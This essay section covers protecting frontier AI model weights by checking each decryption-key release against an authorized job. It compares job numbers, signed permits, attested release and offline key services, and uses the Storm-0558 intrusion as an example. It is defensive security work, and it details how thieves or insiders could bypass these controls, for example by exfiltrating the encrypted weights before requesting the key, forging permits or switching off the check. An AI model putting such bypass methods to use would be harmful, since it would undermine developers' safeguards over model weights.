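Supporters of the check can reply that attacks in which the key release matches an authorized job are harder to carry out, and that other systems monitor for them. One stolen credential or one administrator's request may be enough without the check, but with it the attacker has to take over a running host, the loading program or an approved account, each of which can have its own monitoring. An attacker who wants the decrypted weights still has to get them out of the building. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized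 copying easier to monitor or prevent, though a compressed copy would weaken that advantage.

Some evidence for this reply comes from the same intrusion. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had previously used more sophisticated hidden networks. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption forced the group to use simpler infrastructure in 2023, which was easier to identify after the discovery. When Microsoft revoked the stolen key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens, then turned almost immediately to phishing (tricking people into giving up access), which many organizations already watch for.

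This shows that closing a route can push a capable group into a more visible one, but not that the group then fails. The reply also depends on the developer watching the other routes, because pushing thieves from the key service onto unmonitored hosts gains the developer very little. The engineer whose account Storm-0558 used in 2021 had joined Microsoft through an acquisition, and Microsoft connected the engineer's laptop to its network without noticing that it was compromised.

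Even capable attackers don't always avoid detection. Storm-0558 was experienced but still set off an alert at the State Department, perhaps because it didn't know about a rule the department had written for itself. Generalizing from this case is risky because the public record mostly contains intrusions that somebody eventually caught.

The reply seems strong enough to justify building the check, especially because administrators and stolen credentials are real dangers even when no state is involved. But a clean record doesn't prove that a state hasn't stolen the weights. To counter that threat, the next spending should address the matched rows of the table, through monitoring on the hosts that load weights, independent rebuilds of the loading program to verify that the result is the same, and a second approval for jobs. Limits on outgoing data could also stop a bulk transfer of decrypted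 weights after a perfect match. Hardware limits on where a key can be used could make a copied key useless elsewhere.

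## Checking the job before releasing the key

Reconciliation flags an improper release only after the thief has the data key. The matching program needs the release's time, identity, host and weight key, along with a list of authorized jobs with open slots. The key service usually has the details of the release when the request arrives. If it could also read the list then, it could apply the same rule and refuse any request that doesn't match a job on the list. A developer who trusts this comparison enough to investigate thefts with it seems to have little reason to wait until after the key is released.

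This argument applies to most of what reconciliation does, but not all of it. In the earlier worked example, a check before release would have accepted the first requests from h1 and h2, and refused h1's second request and the 11:00 request from an unknown host. But it would also have refused h9, a legitimate replacement whose scheduler entry hadn't arrived yet, and it would have missed job B, which loaded the weights without requesting a key.

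When the check comes before the key release, a false alarm can stop an authorized job from starting. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a thief could steal before someone acts on an alarm raised after release.

### How much time an alarm leaves

Copying *S* terabytes at *B* gigabits per second takes 8,000 × *S*/*B* seconds. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table shows how much a thief could copy before the developer cuts off the host, if copying starts when the key is released. The five-minute delay is AWS's average for delivering log entries, and the other response times are assumptions.

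| Response | Time after release | Share of 1 TB copied | Share of a compressed 0.1 TB copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-real-time alert, automatic cutoff | 10 seconds | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| Log file, automatic cutoff | 5 minutes | 37.5% | All |
| Log file, then a person investigates | 20 minutes | All | All |

A prompt alert could interrupt the copying, but the five-minute alert may come too late even for the full-sized model. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities, and a thief could copy that much, a quarter of a terabyte, in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

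The quick responses in the table also depend on cutting off the host automatically, so every false alarm would shut down a legitimate replica. That is at least as disruptive as refusing the replica its key. Any alarm fast enough to save the weights can therefore stop legitimate work, which is the usual objection to checking the job first.

If the thief already holds the encrypted weights, even an alert within ten seconds would come too late, because the data key is 32 bytes and can leave the building in a single network message. A careful thief would steal the encrypted file first, perhaps at 10 megabits per second over nine days, and then request the key. Copying the file creates no entry in the key log.

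Once a thief has the encrypted weights, a limit on outgoing data doesn't protect the key, because 32 bytes fit under any practical limit. The limit helps prevent theft of the encrypted weights themselves, but only if they are stored behind it and not in ordinary cloud storage. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has organizations use encrypted physical media when a transfer between sites would exceed its bandwidth limit. Someone who stole such a disk would need only its key, so the keys for those disks are good candidates for a check before release.

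Another precaution is to withhold the encrypted file itself. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) outlines a design in which a machine has to pass attestation before it may download the encrypted model or receive the key. A thief could still copy the file from storage by another route, but an unapproved machine couldn't get it just by requesting it.

### What a refusal costs

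A false alarm takes up an investigator's time, while a false refusal keeps a host from starting. If 1 percent of the invented fleet's 4,000 daily requests arrived before their job entries, the key service would refuse 40 hosts a day. Most would start slightly late, because the loading program could retry every 30 seconds until the entry appeared. If 0.1 percent of requests never matched an entry, the fleet would lose four starts a day, and the scheduler could try other hosts.

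A fault that blocks every request is much worse. Running replicas could keep answering users because they already have the weights in memory, but the fleet couldn't replace lost replicas. In the example, preemption, crashes and failed hosts remove about 1,000 replicas a day, or 42 an hour. The fleet would shrink by about 4 percent in the first hour and by about a quarter in six hours, possibly when autoscaling should be expanding it.

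Large training runs have less slack. At the Llama 3 run's rate of one interruption every 2.8 hours, a run has a 30 percent chance of at least one interruption in any hour. If the replacement host couldn't get the key, all 16,384 GPUs might have to wait.

Some of this risk exists without the check. Hosts already depend on the key service to decrypt the weights, and a scheduler that is down can't assign new hosts anyway. The check adds a connection between the two systems, which can fail. A connection that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The check also makes errors in the job record affect key releases immediately.

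The developer has to decide in advance what the key service should do when it can't read the job record. Releasing keys anyway would let an intruder bypass the check by breaking the connection, but refusing would let a fault stop new work. The same answer probably won't suit every key. Work on an unreleased research model can usually wait a few hours, so refusal seems right. A model with millions of users needs a fallback, such as emergency approval by two engineers.

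Wrong records cause more trouble than late ones because repeating the query doesn't fix them. If the scheduler never removes a replaced host from its list, the key service may accept a request from a machine that has left the job.

### A job number in the request

The most direct way to check first is to require each host start's unique number in the key request.

1. The scheduler assigns a start to a host. It creates a number and writes it to a table with the host, identity, weight key and an expiry time.
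2. The host puts the number in its key request and signs the whole request with its workload identity, so nobody can move the number to a different request.
3. The key service looks up the number and checks that the host, identity, key and time agree with the table.
4. If they agree, the key service marks the number as used, returns the data key and logs the number with the release.

Checking the job before releasing the key would stop an administrator from getting the key without a job, and a thief from getting it with a copied credential on a foreign host. It would also block a second request for the same job start. The log would be easier to reconcile because each release would be recorded with its job.

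A cloud provider's standard key service may not be able to make this lookup. On AWS, the encryption context can't carry a number that the scheduler creates after encryption. The developer could put a broker in front of KMS, a small program that checks the table and has sole permission to decrypt. KMS would then log the broker as the requester every time, so the broker would have to log the hosts itself, and its log would need the same protection from editing.

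The matching program must still check where the table's entries came from, because someone who can write to the table could add a job one second before requesting the key, and the key service would accept it. The program should compare each number with the separate record of approvals and look for entries that were added very close to the time of the request or changed afterwards.

### A single-use permit from the scheduler

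A permit is a signed message containing the scheduler's decision. The host sends it to the key service, which can then check the decision without contacting the scheduler.

1. The host creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the public key to the scheduler.
2. The scheduler signs a permit containing the job, host, weight key, expiry time, a unique serial number and the host's public key.
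3. The host sends the permit and the wrapped data key to the key service, and proves that it holds the private key.
4. The key service checks the signature and the expiry time. It also checks that nobody has used the serial number, and records it as used.
5. The key service encrypts the data key with the host's public key and sends it back.

If the scheduler fails after step 2, hosts with permits can still load the weights. A thief who copies a permit can't use it without the private key. A thief who controls the host could use the permit before the real program does, but the real program's request would then fail, and a failed start is easier to notice than an extra line in a log.

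If the reply containing the data key is lost, the host has used its only permit and can't load the model. The key service could allow repeat requests for a few minutes, provided that it encrypts every reply with the same public key. A repeat then gives nobody new access, and the log can group the attempts under one serial number instead of showing a surplus release.

The expiry time raises the same problem as the width of the matching window. With the startup delays assumed earlier, 0.8 percent of legitimate requests, or 32 a day in the invented fleet, would arrive after a ten-minute permit had expired. The hosts making those requests would need new permits, and the scheduler should cancel the old ones. The key service also needs one shared list of used serial numbers. If two regions kept separate lists, a thief could use the same permit once in each, so a permit should name the region where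 it works.

The scheduler's signing key is an attractive target because anyone who steals it can forge permits, much as Storm-0558 forged Microsoft login tokens. Reconciliation should compare the permits that hosts used with the scheduler's record of permits issued. A used permit missing from that record would be strong evidence of forgery. The matching program also has to find an approval for each permit, since an intruder who controls the scheduler can make it issue genuine permits without approval.

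### Release only to approved software

Attested release, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, checks the software instead of the job.

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a more detailed version in September 2026. Its open standard, Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

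1. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key service, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists fingerprints of the approved serving software.
2. The serving program asks the key service for a challenge, which is a fresh value that works only once.
3. The processor signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the software's fingerprint and a temporary public key. The manifest can require evidence from the GPU as well.
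4. The key service checks the signatures, the fingerprint and the freshness of the evidence, and whether anyone has revoked the relevant certificates.
5. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the key with the temporary public key. Someone who relays another machine's evidence gets a reply they can't read.

Checking the job before releasing the key prevents a thief from requesting the key with their own script, even from a genuine host with a valid credential. The thief has to use approved software, which shouldn't reveal the data key or the weights. Siddique cautions that an approved fingerprint doesn't make software safe. An approved program that can export the weights can still do so after attestation.

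Public evidence for WCM is limited so far. In Siddique's demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key to the approved software and refused to release it after the fingerprint changed. It used synthetic evidence and loaded no weights. The standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware.

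The challenge in step 2 comes from the key service, not a scheduler. It proves that the request is new, but not that anybody ordered the work. None of the checks Siddique describes involves a job number. An intruder who can start the approved software on suitable hardware could get the key released to that software, and then use the running model or look for a flaw in the program.

The chip company NVIDIA makes a similar assumption in its reference architecture for confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the release decision to a separate "key-release authority", which doesn't administer the cluster by default. The cluster's operator can't read the weights or the keys, but NVIDIA trusts it for "correct scheduling mechanics". In the version for virtual machines, NVIDIA trusts it for correct launches. Reconciliation would test that trust by comparing each launch with an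 approved job.

Matching key releases to jobs is harder when the model runs at a customer's site, because the customer controls the job record. The builder can't assume that a customer who wants extra copies of the model will report them honestly. If the contract allows 20 replicas, the builder can check the key log against that limit, but the limit doesn't explain why each replica was started.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a "composition attack", in which an intruder extracts the weights after the key is released by combining operations that are each authorized. According to the SL5 draft, current accelerators lack a way to prevent this. The draft describes Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's built-in software attests to the sequence of tasks, as one promising approach. That would give a developer evidence of what a job did, which a fingerprint taken at startup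 can't provide, but it wouldn't show who ordered the job.

WCM also requires the serving program to renew its authorization at regular intervals. If the program fails to renew in time, it must stop serving and erase its key. A developer could use each renewal to check that the job is still authorized, so cancelling a job would also stop the copy already running.

However, renewal makes outages more dangerous. If replicas had to renew hourly, a key service fault lasting more than an hour could stop all 1,000 replicas in the invented fleet, including those that had loaded the weights days before. The fleet would also make 24,000 renewals a day in addition to its 4,000 releases. The matching program would have to count renewals and releases separately, or it would report thousands of surplus releases.

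### A key service that stays offline

Under "controlled availability", Pattern Labs and Anthropic let either a person or a program connect the offline key service when a host needs it. A manual version could work as follows:

1. Two people approve a job and the time when it will load the weights.
2. Just before that time, an operator connects the key service to the inference system.
3. The approved hosts request the data key, with attestation if the developer uses it.
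4. The operator disconnects the key service, and the matching program compares the releases with the approved job before the next connection.

This blocks every request made while the service is disconnected, including one from an administrator with full permission to decrypt. It gives less protection the more often the model loads. With three loads a week and a ten-minute connection for each, the service is reachable 0.3 percent of the time. With 50 loads at random times each day, as in the earlier example of an unreleased model, it is reachable about 29 percent of the time.

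A developer could group research jobs into six ten-minute loading periods a day, which would cut the 29 percent to about 4 percent. But a job that crashed just after a period might wait nearly four hours to restart. Connecting automatically for each job avoids the wait, but an intruder who can submit a job may then be able to connect the service too.

Reconciliation must still check every release made while the service is connected, because a thief who knows the schedule can send a request at the same time as the real hosts. It should also compare the connections with the approved jobs. A connection at night that matches no approved job deserves investigation even if nobody requested a key, because someone may have been testing the route.

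RAND's two highest security levels also create a practical conflict because they effectively require the key service to run inside the enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to keep running to preserve its keys in memory. In that case, the developer would have to disconnect it from the network without shutting it down.

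### Why a second system should still check

The next table compares how each design would handle five thefts if the developer used it alone and it worked as intended.

| Attempt | Job number | Permit | Attested release | Offline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copied credential on a foreign host | Refused | Refused | Refused unless the host runs approved software | Refused while disconnected |
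| A second request on a genuine host | Refused | Refused, apart from a repeated reply | Released only to approved software | Released while connected |
| Approved software started without a job | Refused | Refused | Released | Released while connected |
| A job from a hijacked but approved account | Released | Released | Released to approved software | Released if someone approves the connection |
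| An administrator who switches off the check | Released | Released | Released | Refused while disconnected, unless the administrator can connect it |

Permits and attested release complement each other. The enclave could send its temporary public key to the scheduler, receive a permit for that key, and present the permit and its attestation to the key service. Release would then require both approved software and a scheduled job on the same machine. To protect against a hijacked scheduler, the key service could also require a second signature from the system that stores approvals, much as WCM requires two signatures on its manifest.

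Even this combination fails if someone can change the key service's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an administrator who makes a small edit and then decrypts the weights. The same could happen with any check that the administrator can remove. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its architecture doesn't cover. Its key-release authority also audits releases, so it would review its own mistakes. A separate team with read-only access to the log should repeat the comparison.

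The later check can also use information that didn't exist at the time of the request. For example, an engineer may deny having submitted the job, or a crash log may show that the host had stopped before the request it supposedly made. But if the second program read the same table and ran the same code as the first, it would repeat the first one's mistakes, so it should get the approvals and host records from their original sources.

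Before enforcing the check, the key service could run it for several weeks and log which requests it would have refused. Reconciliation would show how many of those were legitimate, and the developer could fix the late or missing records behind the mistaken refusals. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) similarly lets developers phase in its 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders over six to 12 months. The research keys are the natural place to begin enforcement, since they protect unreleased models and refusing a request for one doesn't interrupt service to users.
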